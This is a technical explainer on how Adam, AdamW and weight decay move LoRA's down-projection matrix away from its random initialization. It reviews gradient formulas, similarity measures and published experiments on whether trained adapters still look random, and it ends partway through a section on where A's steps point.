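# How Adam and weight decay change LoRA's down-projection matrix during training

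## LoRA's two matrices and the AdamW update rule

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a large neural network, that is, to train an already trained model further on new data. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed leaving those weights unchanged and training two small matrices for each chosen weight matrix, whose product is added to it as a correction. Together, the small matrices form an adapter, which people store, share and swap as a separate file that can be thousands of times smaller than the model.

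One of the two matrices, A, starts out as random numbers, and several studies have found that it still looks random when training ends. What we can infer about learning from that finding depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. LoRA is usually trained with Adam or its close relative AdamW, and the details of both rules directly affect how A changes.

### The frozen matrix and the adapter

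A layer of the network takes in n numbers and gives out d numbers by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W0, which has d rows and n columns. The number of inputs, n, is the layer's width. With LoRA the layer uses

W = W0 + sBA

in place of W0, and training changes only A and B. A has r rows and n columns, so it reduces the n inputs to r numbers; hence its name, the down-projection. B has d rows and r columns and turns those r numbers into a contribution to the d outputs, which makes it the up-projection. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W0 holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 16 hold 131,072 between them, under 1% as many.

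The scaling factor s is a constant, usually alpha/r, where the user picks alpha. Hu and colleagues set alpha to the first rank they tried and did not tune it, reasoning that under Adam, tuning alpha is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate if the initialization is scaled appropriately. Practice varies; Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning experimentally, kept alpha at 32 for ranks from 1 to 512, so s ranged from 32 down to about 0.06.

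### How A and B start

B starts at zero, so the product BA is also zero and the model begins fine-tuning with exactly the outputs it had before. A cannot start at zero as well, because the gradient of each matrix contains the other as a factor. If both were zero, both gradients would stay zero and neither matrix would change.

Starting with A at zero and B random would also preserve the model's outputs, so the usual choice needs another reason. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, offer the intuition that a random A discards part of the layer's input, which is often redundant, whereas a random B confines the correction to a few arbitrary directions in the output. Their theorem assumes the random matrix stays fixed during training, so it is only suggestive for ordinary LoRA, which trains both matrices. For ordinary LoRA, Liao and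 Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, cite an analysis by Hayou and colleagues in which starting with a random A allows a larger learning rate. Still, starting one matrix at zero is a convention. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports that starting both matrices away from zero generally does not hurt the fine-tuned model and makes LoRA more robust to a learning rate set too low.

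Hu and colleagues describe A's random starting value, A0, as Gaussian. PEFT, the standard open-source library for LoRA and similar methods, instead draws A0 from a "Kaiming-uniform" distribution by default. According to its documentation page, Hugging Face's *LoRA*, this matches the reference implementation that accompanied the original paper. Users can choose a Gaussian start instead.

Kaiming-uniform is a family of uniform distributions whose range depends on the width n and on a parameter that is also called a. PyTorch, the framework underneath PEFT, sets this parameter to √5 in its own LoRA layer. A PyTorch forum thread, *How are layer weights and biases initialized by default?*, gives the arithmetic. The gain is √(2/(1 + a²)), which is √(1/3) for a = √5. Dividing the gain by √n gives the standard deviation, 1/√(3n), and multiplying that by √3 gives the limit of the range, 1/√n. Each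 entry of A0 is therefore drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. A comment in the code for PyTorch's ordinary linear layer gives the same range for the same setting.

For n = 4096, the limit is 1/64, or 0.0156, and the standard deviation is 0.0090. Thinking Machines give PEFT's starting "scale" as 1/√n, which is the limit. Mistaking it for the standard deviation would overstate the size of A0 by a factor of 1.73. In the common transformer design, one matrix in each block has four times as many inputs as the rest, so the limit there is 0.0078 and the standard deviation is 0.0045.

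The dependence on √n keeps A's output steady across widths. Each of the r numbers that A produces is a sum of n products. If the layer's inputs are independent and about 1 in size, that sum has a standard deviation of √(n × 1/(3n)), or 0.58, however wide the layer is. The entries of A0 are therefore smaller in a wider layer, so an optimizer that moves every entry by a similar amount will change a wide layer's A0 proportionally more.

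### The gradients

Let G stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W: a table with d rows and n columns, in which each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding weight rises. Full fine-tuning would use G directly. LoRA can reach W only through A and B. Raising the entry of B in row i and column k by a small amount adds s times that amount of A's row k to row i of W. Raising the entry of A in row k and column j adds s times that amount of B's column k to column j of W. Summing the effects on the loss gives

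gradient for B = sGAᵀ

gradient for A = sBᵀG

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.

B is zero at the first step, so every entry of A's gradient is zero, whatever the data. B's gradient is nonzero because A0 is random, so B moves first. Thinking Machines conclude that A's learning rate is irrelevant at the very start. From the second step on, A receives a gradient proportional to B, which is still tiny.

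The formula for A's gradient also shows how A could retain information about the training data. For a single token (the word or piece of a word that a language model handles at one position), G is the product of two vectors: g, the gradient at the layer's output, and x, the layer's input. A's gradient is then s(Bᵀg)xᵀ, and Liao and Yu observe that every row of it is a multiple of x. Over a batch of many tokens, each row is a weighted sum of their inputs. Under plain gradient descent, each row of the displacement (the trained A minus A0) would therefore be a combination of inputs that the layer received during training, and would retain partial information about the data. Adam rescales every entry separately, so the rows are no longer exact combinations of those inputs, though they may still contain some of the same information.

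### From gradient descent to AdamW

Plain gradient descent changes a weight θ by

θ ← θ − ηg

where g is now the gradient for that one weight and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.0002. If the gradient is a thousand times smaller, so is the movement.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

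The running average m includes the gradient's sign, so opposing gradients cancel, while v averages the squared gradient and reflects only its size. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how fast old gradients fade. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, m reflects roughly the last ten steps and v roughly the last thousand.

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early in a run. Adam makes up for this by dividing each by the total weight it has so far given to real gradients:

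m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

where t is the number of the step. At step 1, for instance, m is 0.1g, and dividing by 0.1 restores g. The correction fades as t grows, quickly for m and over a few thousand steps for v, which is longer than many LoRA runs last. The weight then moves:

θ ← θ − η × m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The fraction is the normalised step. Its numerator is the averaged gradient m̂, and √v̂ in its denominator is the gradient's recent root-mean-square size, so the step measures the gradient relative to its typical magnitude. At B's first update, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the absolute value of g. For every entry of B whose gradient magnitude is well above ε, the normalised step is therefore almost exactly +1 or −1, and the entry ends up about one learning rate away from zero.

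The constant ε (epsilon) prevents division by zero. Both of A's averages are still zero at its first update, so the normalised step would be 0/0 without epsilon. Adding epsilon to the denominator makes the step 0. Epsilon also shrinks the step for any weight whose gradients are comparable in size to epsilon or smaller, and A's gradients can be that small.

AdamW stores the two averages for every weight it trains but not for frozen weights, which helps explain LoRA's appeal. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory for training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

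AdamW differs from Adam in its treatment of weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero that discourages them from growing large. In PyTorch's *Adam* the decay enters as an addition to the gradient: the optimizer replaces g with g + λθ, where λ is the decay coefficient, before it updates the averages. The pull then goes through the same normalisation as everything else, and its strength comes to depend on the size of the gradients around it. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW to separate the two. At each step AdamW multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ) and takes the Adam step from the gradient of the loss alone:

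θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η × m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

This is decoupled weight decay. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* applies the multiplication before it updates the moving averages, even when the gradient is zero. A's gradient is zero on the first step of a LoRA run because B starts at zero, so only decay changes A on that step. Decay pulls A towards zero and away from its starting value, A0, whereas it pulls B towards its starting value.

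Default settings matter here because many people never change them. In PyTorch, epsilon is 10⁻⁸ for both Adam and AdamW, but the decay coefficient is zero for Adam and 0.01 for AdamW. Hugging Face's Trainer, which many people use to run LoRA, passes its own settings to the optimizer, and these have long been 10⁻⁸ for epsilon and zero for decay. "AdamW with default settings" can therefore mean training with or without weight decay, depending on whether the writer meant PyTorch's defaults or Trainer's. The optimizer's name can also be ambiguous. Hu and colleagues write that they use Adam, but cite both the Adam and AdamW papers.

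### Why the state of A matters

Adapters are often shared without their training data, so someone who downloads or audits one may want to work out from the weights what it was trained to do. A is a natural place to look, since the adapter cannot respond to any feature of the input that A maps to zero. Arrow, a method in PEFT for choosing among several adapters, already relies on the weights in this way. According to Hugging Face, it summarises each adapter by the top right singular vector of BA, the input direction that BA amplifies most, and sends each token to the adapters whose directions match it best. That direction is always a combination of A's rows, so it can reflect the task through A itself if training has fitted those rows to the data. If the rows are still essentially A0, the direction can reflect the task only through how B combines r random directions. Zhu and colleagues found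 that trained A matrices resembled one another when they shared a starting value, even across different tasks, which suggests that A stayed close to A0 in their runs. But an A that has barely moved might mean either that there was little for it to learn from the data or that the learning rate, epsilon and length of the run kept it near A0. An auditor who cannot tell which is true does not know whether the weights are evidence about the data.

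## What it means for a trained A to look random

Saying that a trained A looks random can mean any of three things: that A is still close to its starting value, A0; that A has the statistics of a random matrix, though perhaps not the one it started as; or that A comes out the same whatever the task. One of these can be true when another is false. If training added fresh noise as large as A0, A would be far from A0 but would still look like a random matrix. If every task moved A in the same direction, A would be far from A0 but would not vary with the task.

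These senses of "random" also need different evidence. To check A's statistics, an auditor needs only the trained A, which an adapter file contains. Checking how close A is to A0 also requires A0, which adapter files normally leave out. Someone must have saved A0 or be able to regenerate it from the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws. Checking whether A varies with the task takes several training runs.

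### The measures

The simplest comparison treats each matrix as one long list of r × n numbers. Let ‖A‖ be the size of A, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity of A and A0 is

cos(A, A0) = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (‖A‖ × ‖A0‖)

The cosine is 1 if A is a positive multiple of A0 and near 0 if the two are unrelated. According to *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), two unrelated random vectors with D entries have an absolute cosine of about √(2/(πD)). An A of rank 16 with 4,096 inputs has 65,536 entries, so the absolute cosine expected by chance is about 0.003. Even a cosine of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence that a trained A started from a particular A0, although almost all of that A would be new. An A described as "similar to its initialization" may therefore have changed only slightly or almost completely.

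Relative displacement is ‖A − A0‖ / ‖A0‖. Unlike the cosine, it also reflects changes in A's overall size.

Both numbers depend on how the adapter's update BA is split into B and A. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) point out in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* that BA equals (BC)(C⁻¹A) for any invertible r × r matrix C. Replacing A with C⁻¹A and B with BC therefore mixes A's rows without changing the model's behaviour. The mixing cannot change A's row space, the set of all linear combinations of A's rows.

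To compare two row spaces, pick r perpendicular unit vectors that span each one, and put them into the columns of two matrices, V₁ and V₂. The overlap is

overlap = ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖² / r

The overlap between two row spaces is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The overlap is 1 when the spaces are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. For two random row spaces it is about r/n, which is 0.004 at rank 16 and width 4,096. Zhu and colleagues call this number the goodness of fit from canonical correlation analysis, while Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, call it a similarity based on principal angles. The two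 formulas are identical when the matrices have the same rank.

Singular values can be computed without A0. They are the r factors by which A stretches or shrinks a particular set of perpendicular input directions. If A's entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, the singular values lie roughly between σ(√n − √r) and σ(√n + √r). With PEFT's default initialization, σ is 1/√(3n), so this range is 0.54 to 0.61 at rank 16 and width 4,096. The range is narrow because a few long random rows are almost perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length. A value well outside it suggests that something other than independent noise shaped the matrix.

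### Four constructed cases

Four artificial versions of a trained A show what each measure can detect. All start from PEFT's default A0 at rank 16 and width 4,096, for which ‖A0‖ is about 2.31. The table also includes an unchanged A0 and a fresh random matrix from another seed.

| Trained A | Cosine with A0 | Relative displacement | Row-space overlap with A0 | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
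| A0 unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| A0 × 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| A0 plus equal noise | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| A0 plus one strong direction | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.95 | one at 1.29, the rest 0.54 to 0.61 |
| A0 with its rows reordered | about 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| A fresh random matrix | about 0 | 1.41 | 0.004 | 0.54 to 0.61 |

Over a long enough run, weight decay alone would halve A0. The cosine and the overlap would stay at exactly 1, so a study that reported only those two numbers would find no change. The displacement would be 0.5, and the singular values would be half their original size. Their relative spread would stay the same, so it wouldn't reveal the change either.

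Adding independent noise with the same norm as A0 gives a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, between A and A0, and half of A's squared norm then comes from the noise. The singular values rise by a factor of √2 but keep the same relative spread, so A looks as random as before by that test. If A0 and the noise are both uniform, a histogram of the entries would reveal the change, because the sum of two uniform draws has a triangular distribution. With a Gaussian A0 and Gaussian noise, the histogram would only get wider.

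In the next case, training adds a single learned direction to A. Every row gains some multiple of the same input vector, and the total addition is half the size of A0. The change is clear in the singular values, one of which is now more than twice as large as noise would produce. It is harder to see in the cosine of 0.89 and the overlap of 0.95. The overlap stays high because it averages over all sixteen dimensions of the row space, and fifteen of them are unchanged.

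Even this test could miss a weaker direction. A standard result in random-matrix theory says that an added direction emerges from the noise band only if its size exceeds roughly σ(rn)^¼, which is 1/16 of ‖A0‖ at this rank and width. This limit doesn't apply to someone who has A0, because they can subtract it to isolate the learned direction, however small it is.

Reordering the rows sends the cosine to about 0 and the displacement to 1.41, the same as for a fresh random matrix. Yet if B's columns are reordered to match, the adapter computes exactly what it did before, and the overlap stays at 1. Reordering is a mild form of mixing. Mixing that multiplies one row by √5 gives A a singular value of 1.29, the same as in the learned-direction case, without any learning. An outlying singular value in A is therefore only suggestive until one checks B or A0. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce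 pure mixing, because A's gradient consists of layer inputs rather than A0's rows. Mixing matters more for adapters that someone has merged or compressed, because the software may have split BA into two new factors.

### A's similarity follows the seed

The best-known evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained LoRA adapters for RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They trained five adapters with different seeds on one task, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. They also trained adapters on four different tasks, once with a shared A0 and once with different A0s. For each layer, they measured the overlap between the row spaces of the trained A's and between the column spaces of the trained B's. The A's were similar only when they started from the same A0, so even adapters for the same task had dissimilar A's if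 their A0s differed. The B's were similar only among adapters for the same task, whatever the seed.

Ban and Ji ran a similar comparison on a larger model to test an interpretation behind two earlier methods for training several adapters together, HydraLoRA and FedSA-LoRA. Both methods share A among the adapters because their designers had noticed that A's from different tasks were very similar and attributed this to shared knowledge. Ban and Ji fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately on the classification and summarization examples in Dolly-15K, a set of human-written instructions. They used rank 8, adapted only the query projection in each attention layer, and trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0003. With the same seed, the A's for the two tasks were highly similar. With different seeds, the A's had little similarity, even when the task was the same. Ban and Ji found the same pattern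 when they split a mixture of Dolly tasks between two simulated clients.

This is strong evidence against the shared-knowledge explanation. If the A's had learned something in common from the tasks, it should have survived a change of seed, and very little did. A control by Zhu and colleagues supports this. When they started A at zero and B at random, the pattern largely reversed, so similarity tracked the starting value of whichever matrix began random. They still interpret the remaining differences in degree as a sign that B matters more.

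B behaves as we would expect from the gradients. Each column of B's first gradient, sGA0ᵀ, is a linear combination of the columns of G. Those columns depend on the task and the model, and changing A0 only changes how they combine.

### What the overlap can miss across seeds

A low overlap between seeds does not show that A learned nothing. Suppose two runs start from different A0s and both add the same strong direction, as in the constructed case above. Their row spaces then share most of one dimension out of sixteen, so the overlap is about 0.04. That is ten times the chance level, but it looks like zero on a chart that runs from 0 to 1. A better test would compare only the directions with the largest singular values. Hu and colleagues did this in the original LoRA paper for two rank-64 adapters trained on GPT-3 from different seeds. They found that the A's shared some of their leading directions,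 whereas two random Gaussian matrices shared none.

The more recent *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* offers similar indirect evidence from image models. It compares the full updates, BA, of adapters trained from different seeds on the same model and task, in layers with n = 768 inputs. The absolute cosine between two updates averages 0.424. If the row spaces of the A's were still random and unrelated, this cosine could not exceed the cosine of the smallest principal angle between those row spaces, which is about 2√(r/n), or 0.29 at rank r = 16. A typical value would be nearer r/n, or 0.02. So unless the adapters had an unusually high rank, or the seeds did not change A0, their A's must have turned towards some of the same input directions.

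Kawamoto and colleagues propose an explanation for the agreement between seeds. Every run on the same model and task begins with the same gradient G. In a simplified model of early training, they prove that every run's update makes progress along −G, so the cosine between updates is positive on average. The proof covers plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a fixed G. They note that it does not guarantee the same result for adapters fully trained with AdamW.

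A study of adapters with several experts is harder to interpret. In *MALoRA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put several pairs of A and B in each layer of LLaMA-2 7B and used a router to choose among them. The A's of different experts overlapped much more than the B's, whose similarity stayed below 0.05. The A's overlapped less when the experts had trained on different tasks than on the same one, and least in multi-task training. Wang and colleagues conclude that A captures general features, but this follows only if the experts they compared began with different A0s, which the paper does not specify. In a separate experiment they gave all the experts in a layer the same A0, which suggests that the A0s normally differed.

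The singular values are not conclusive either. Stacking the experts' A's into one matrix gave singular values from 0.25 to 2.75. For eight unrelated random A's of rank 8 and width 4,096, the values would all lie within about 13% of their midpoint, so the experts' A's were clearly not independent random matrices. But a shared A0 would also produce a wide spread, because near-copies of the same rows give a few large values and many small ones. Without a comparison to the spread from a shared A0 alone, the observed spread is weak evidence of learning.

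### How far A moves from its own A0

Comparing seeds shows where A's similarity comes from but does not directly measure how far A has moved. Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025) compared trained A's with A0 in *IPA*. They adapted Flan-T5, a Google language model, to each of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, using a few examples per task. All runs started from the same A0, lasted the same number of steps and reached zero training loss. For each task, they joined the A's from all adapted layers into one vector, then computed cosines between the vectors. They found that the trained A's were still "pretty similar" to A0 and varied little between tasks. The B's formed clusters of related tasks that closely matched the clusters from full fine-tuning.

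The first of these results is direct evidence that A stayed fairly close to A0, at least in direction. But a cosine computed over all layers at once could be high even if a few layers moved a lot, and a uniform change in A's size would not affect it.

The comparison between tasks is less informative than it looks because it does not treat A and B alike. B starts at zero, so a trained B consists entirely of what training added. For full fine-tuning, Yin and colleagues subtracted the original weights before comparing tasks. They did not subtract A0 from A, so the shared A0 raises every cosine. If each task gave A an unrelated displacement a fifth as large as A0, any two trained A's would still have a cosine of 0.96, and the table of cosines would look uniform. A fair comparison with B would use A − A0, and it might or might not show the same clusters of tasks. Until someone makes that comparison,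 the claim that A does not vary with the task rests mostly on A not having moved much.

Ban and Ji followed individual adapters through training and reached a similar conclusion about distance. They compared the checkpoint after the second step with the final one, since B is zero before training and has no direction to compare. A's row space hardly changed, while B's column space changed a lot. They also measured changes in each column's length and direction separately. A's columns changed in length but very little in direction, and most of the change in direction was in B. Their length measure averages absolute changes, so it does not show whether A's columns grew or shrank. The result held for a second model, Qwen2-7B, on 3,000 English examples from a different dataset.

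### Learning rate, run length and reinforcement learning

None of these three similarity experiments varied the optimizer's settings or the length of the run, so they do not show whether the data or the settings kept A near A0. Zhu and colleagues do not report the optimizer, learning rate, number of steps or weight decay for their comparison. Yin and colleagues used a fixed number of steps but do not say how many, and they name Adam only for their main benchmarks. Ban and Ji give the most detail, but they name AdamW only for their later experiments and do not mention weight decay.

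We can estimate the length of Ban and Ji's training run from their figures. For Qwen2-7B, three passes over 3,000 examples in batches of 32 take about 280 steps, or about 140 if the optimizer updated the weights only after every two batches, as their settings suggest. Many fine-tuning runs are much longer. For instance, the multi-task recipe of Wang and colleagues uses AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0005 for three passes over 180,000 examples. In batches of 4, that is 135,000 steps, or about 34,000 if each of their four processors handled its own batch. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their similarity analysis used this recipe. If it did, it measured A after a very long run, in a study where the case that A learned something is among the stronger ones.

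In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters with Adam at four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005. They used eight Llama and Qwen models and a mix of school and competition mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produced several answers to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. They tracked how far the row and column spaces of BA turned during training. The row space of BA is the same as A's if B's columns are linearly independent.

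With the usual start, where A is random and B is zero, the column space, which belongs to B, generally turned more than A's row space. When A started at zero and B at random, the row space turned more. This agrees with the control by Zhu and colleagues. A few steps can redirect a matrix that began at zero, but the updates to a matrix that began random must first become larger than its starting values. At low learning rates, reinforcement learning turned the column space much faster than supervised fine-tuning, and the gap narrowed as the learning rate rose. But this difference was mainly in B, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning moves A further.

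Liu and colleagues measured how far A turned from its direction at step 5, rather than from A0. This makes little difference at moderate rates. At the highest rate, four Adam steps of up to about 0.005 each could move an entry of A by 0.02 if they all had the same sign, and the largest entries of A0 are close to that size at a width of 2,048. Adam could therefore overwrite much of A0 by step 5, and A could still appear stable for the rest of the run. Few people would train at that rate, since accuracy collapsed there in both kinds of training.

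## How Adam turns A's small gradients into full-size steps

Under plain gradient descent, A moves little when its gradient is small, and there is a published argument that A can be treated as fixed. Adam largely removes the link between gradient size and step size.

### A under plain gradient descent

Suppose that G, the gradient for the full weight matrix, stays constant during training. We can break G down into singular directions. Each one pairs a unit vector v in the layer's input space with a unit vector u in its output space, and has a strength σ, its singular value, so that Gv = σu and Gᵀu = σv. (Here σ describes G, not the spread of A0's entries.)

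Let a = Av, the r numbers that A produces when the input is v, and let b = Bᵀu, which is B's component along u. From the gradient formulas for A and B, each step of gradient descent gives

a ← a − ηsσb

b ← b − ηsσa

with both right-hand sides using the old values. B starts at zero, so b does too. If the steps are small, the solution after t steps is

a = a₀ cosh(sσηt)

b = −a₀ sinh(sσηt)

where cosh and sinh are the hyperbolic cosine and sine. For a small number x, sinh x is about x and cosh x is about 1 + x²/2. B therefore grows in proportion to x = sσηt, while A's change grows with its square, because A cannot move until B has.

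| sσηt | Growth of A's component | Size of B's component relative to A's starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 52% |
| 1 | 54% | 118% |
| 2 | 276% | 363% |

Even the changes in the lower rows may not be visible when the whole matrix is compared with A0. A random A0 spreads its squared size about evenly over all n input directions, so at width 4,096, 54% growth along one direction moves A by only 0.54/√4096, or 0.8%, of A0's overall size.

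A constant G is unrealistic because the gradient usually shrinks as the model learns. If G keeps its directions and changes only in strength, the same solution holds with σt replaced by the sum of σ over the steps, and A stops changing when the gradient vanishes. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) derives solutions with the same two functions in a different setting, where a growing denominator makes the solutions level off.

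### The fixed-projection argument

While B is small, A is nearly constant, so Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation*, approximate the change in W from one gradient step as −ηGP, where P = s²AᵀA. They neglect the term −ηs²BBᵀG, which comes from the change in A and is second order in B. Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. With PEFT's default initialization, P scales the gradient along a typical input direction by s²r/(3n), which is about 0.005 at rank 16, width 4,096 and s = 2. Gradient descent through the adapter is then about 200 times slower than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

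Hao, Cao and Mou (2024), in *FLORA*, had already turned this picture into a general claim about LoRA. If A stays at A0 and s is 1, the total change in W after a run of gradient descent is

−η × (sum of the gradients G) × A0ᵀA0

Multiplying by A0ᵀ compresses each row of the gradient G from n numbers to r, and multiplying by A0 expands it back to n. Averaged over random choices of A0, the result is proportional to G. In this view, LoRA projects the gradient with a fixed random matrix, A.

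Their theorem assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with one learning rate η for both matrices, and gradients whose sum never exceeds some size L. They conclude that A's movement is negligible when η is much smaller than 1/L. For a constant G, the sum grows with every step, so ηL is at least σηt and the condition corresponds to the top rows of the table. A longer run therefore needs a smaller learning rate to meet it. At ηL = 0.1, their bound allows A to change by 1%, while the exact solution gives at most 0.5%.

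The proof has a gap where it bounds the sum of the squared gradients by the square of their sum, which fails when gradients cancel. For example, suppose A and B are single numbers and the gradient alternates between g and −g, with ηg = 0.1. The sum never exceeds g, so the theorem limits the change in A to about 1%. But every pair of steps multiplies A by 1 − (ηg)², or 0.99, so A shrinks by 2% after four steps and by half after 138. The conclusion holds if L instead bounds the sum of the gradients' sizes, but with noisy minibatches that sum keeps growing throughout the run.

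How much A changes also depends on the size of the change a task requires. At sσηt = 0.1, with rank 16, width 4,096 and s = 2, the adapter has changed W along the relevant direction by only 0.00026. If a task needs a change of 0.1 along that direction, then by the same formulas sσηt must reach about 2.5, at which point A's component is six times its starting value. So even under gradient descent, A looks fixed only while the adapter has changed W fairly little in any one direction.

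Hao and colleagues tested the approximation on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using a simple network with a rank-8 adapter on its first layer. Training B alone performed about as well as training both matrices, and its curve matched that of an explicit random projection. This supports the argument, but only for one small network at one learning rate, 0.01. Their main experiments, on summarization and translation, used Adafactor, which resembles Adam in dividing gradients by a running estimate of their size, so the theorem does not cover the LoRA runs in those experiments. This does not affect their own method, which projects the full gradient directly and does not need LoRA's A to stay still.

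*GoRA* (2025), by contrast, derives the compression only for LoRA-FA, a variant that freezes A, and offers it as a hypothesis for ordinary LoRA.

### Why the size of the gradient cancels

The argument's main premise does not hold under Adam. Multiplying every gradient in a run by the same positive constant c makes both m̂ and √v̂ c times as large, so the normalised step m̂/√v̂ is unchanged, as Kingma and Ba pointed out when they introduced Adam. This holds as long as epsilon is negligible, which is not always true for A. When epsilon is negligible, an entry of A moves as far as an entry of B whose gradients follow the same pattern over time but are a thousand times larger.

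Adam also cancels the scaling factor s, which multiplies the gradients of both matrices. A larger s therefore moves A further under gradient descent but doesn't change the length of A's steps under Adam. It still changes how much each step affects the model, because it multiplies BA. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) builds on this difference. With Adam-type optimizers, the change in W from moving one matrix while holding the other fixed is proportional to αη, and the extra change from moving both at once is proportional to αη².

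That work swept alpha and the learning rate for Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. With alpha at 16, LoRA needed a learning rate roughly ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and that best rate was 0.00002 for the smaller model on one dataset. With alpha at 256 or more, LoRA did well at the full fine-tuning rate and reached a lower loss than it could with a raised learning rate. Each of A's steps is then about a tenth as long as at alpha 16. Two adapters could therefore fit the same data about equally well but have quite different displacements of A, just because one was trained with a higher alpha and the other with a higher learning rate.

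Because Adam cancels the scale of the gradients, it also weakens a common explanation for slow LoRA training. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025) argue in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* that because B starts at zero and A is small, both gradients could stay small and uninformative for many steps. Under Adam, small gradients alone would not slow either matrix down unless they were as small as epsilon, but uninformative gradients would, because gradients whose signs keep changing largely average out in m̂.

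### A's first steps

A's gradients start at zero and grow with B, so A's early steps depend on how Adam averages those gradients over time. The figures in this part are calculations from Adam's formulas with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a negligible epsilon, not measurements.

Take one entry of A whose gradient is 0 at step 1 and g at step 2. Both averages are still zero after step 1. At step 2,

m = 0.1g, so m̂ = 0.1g/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.526g

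v = 0.001g², so v̂ = 0.001g²/(1 − 0.999²) = 0.500g²

The square root of v̂ is 0.707 times the size of g, so the normalised step has size 0.526/0.707, or 0.74, whether g is a thousandth or a millionth. B's first step had size 1, so A's first nonzero step is about three-quarters as large. Under gradient descent, if one step takes B's component to a thousandth of A's, the next step changes A's component by only a millionth of its value.

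If B's steps keep the same sign and G is steady, B grows linearly with time, and so does A's gradient (0, g, 2g, 3g and so on). The newest gradient is always the largest so far. Because m̂ reflects roughly the last ten steps and v̂ a much longer period, the numerator of Adam's update becomes larger than the denominator.

| Step | Normalised step if the gradient is constant from step 2 | Normalised step if the gradient grows in proportion to time |
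|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.53 |

If a gradient has grown linearly from zero, the average of its squares is a third of the newest square, so its root-mean-square size is the newest gradient divided by √3. If m̂ equalled the newest gradient, the step size would be √3, or about 1.73. Two effects make it smaller. m̂ lags about nine steps behind the gradient, which matters less as the run goes on, and v̂ gives less and less weight to the small early gradients, which matters more. The step size therefore peaks at about 1.62 near step 300.

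Few real runs would follow the right-hand column for that long, because B's growth slows when its gradients change sign, the loss flattens or the schedule lowers the learning rate. Still, A can take longer steps than B for a while, even though A's gradients started at zero.

With a learning rate of 0.0002, the step of 0.74 moves an entry of A by 0.00015. The entries of A0 have a standard deviation of 0.0090 at width 4,096, so the first real update moves the whole matrix by 1.6% of its size.

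### How large a step can be

Liao and Yu prove a limit on these steps that holds for any sequence of gradients, however large or small, and for any width. Provided β₁² is less than β₂, the normalised step cannot exceed

1/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

which is about 73 with the usual constants. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the two averages and then allows for the worst possible effect of Adam's early-run corrections. That allowance is a factor of 10. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, however, the corrections never enlarge the step, so the limit falls to about 7.3.

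Kingma and Ba give a smaller upper limit for these constants, 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. An entry's normalised step comes close to this limit when the entry gets a single nonzero gradient after thousands of steps of zeros. The step can exceed the limit, and would approach 7.3 if the gradient grew by 11% at every step for long enough. Over 200 steps such a gradient would grow more than a billionfold, so this case matters little in practice.

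This limit on step size is useful for LoRA because it does not depend on the size of the gradient. It rules out very long steps but does not guarantee that A moves, because an entry whose gradients cancel can have a normalised step near zero.

### Where A's steps point

The size of a step does not indicate whether A is learning from the data. For one token, every row of A's gradient is a multiple of the layer's input x. Liao and Yu prove that this still holds after Adam rescales each entry separately, when the input stays the same from step to step.

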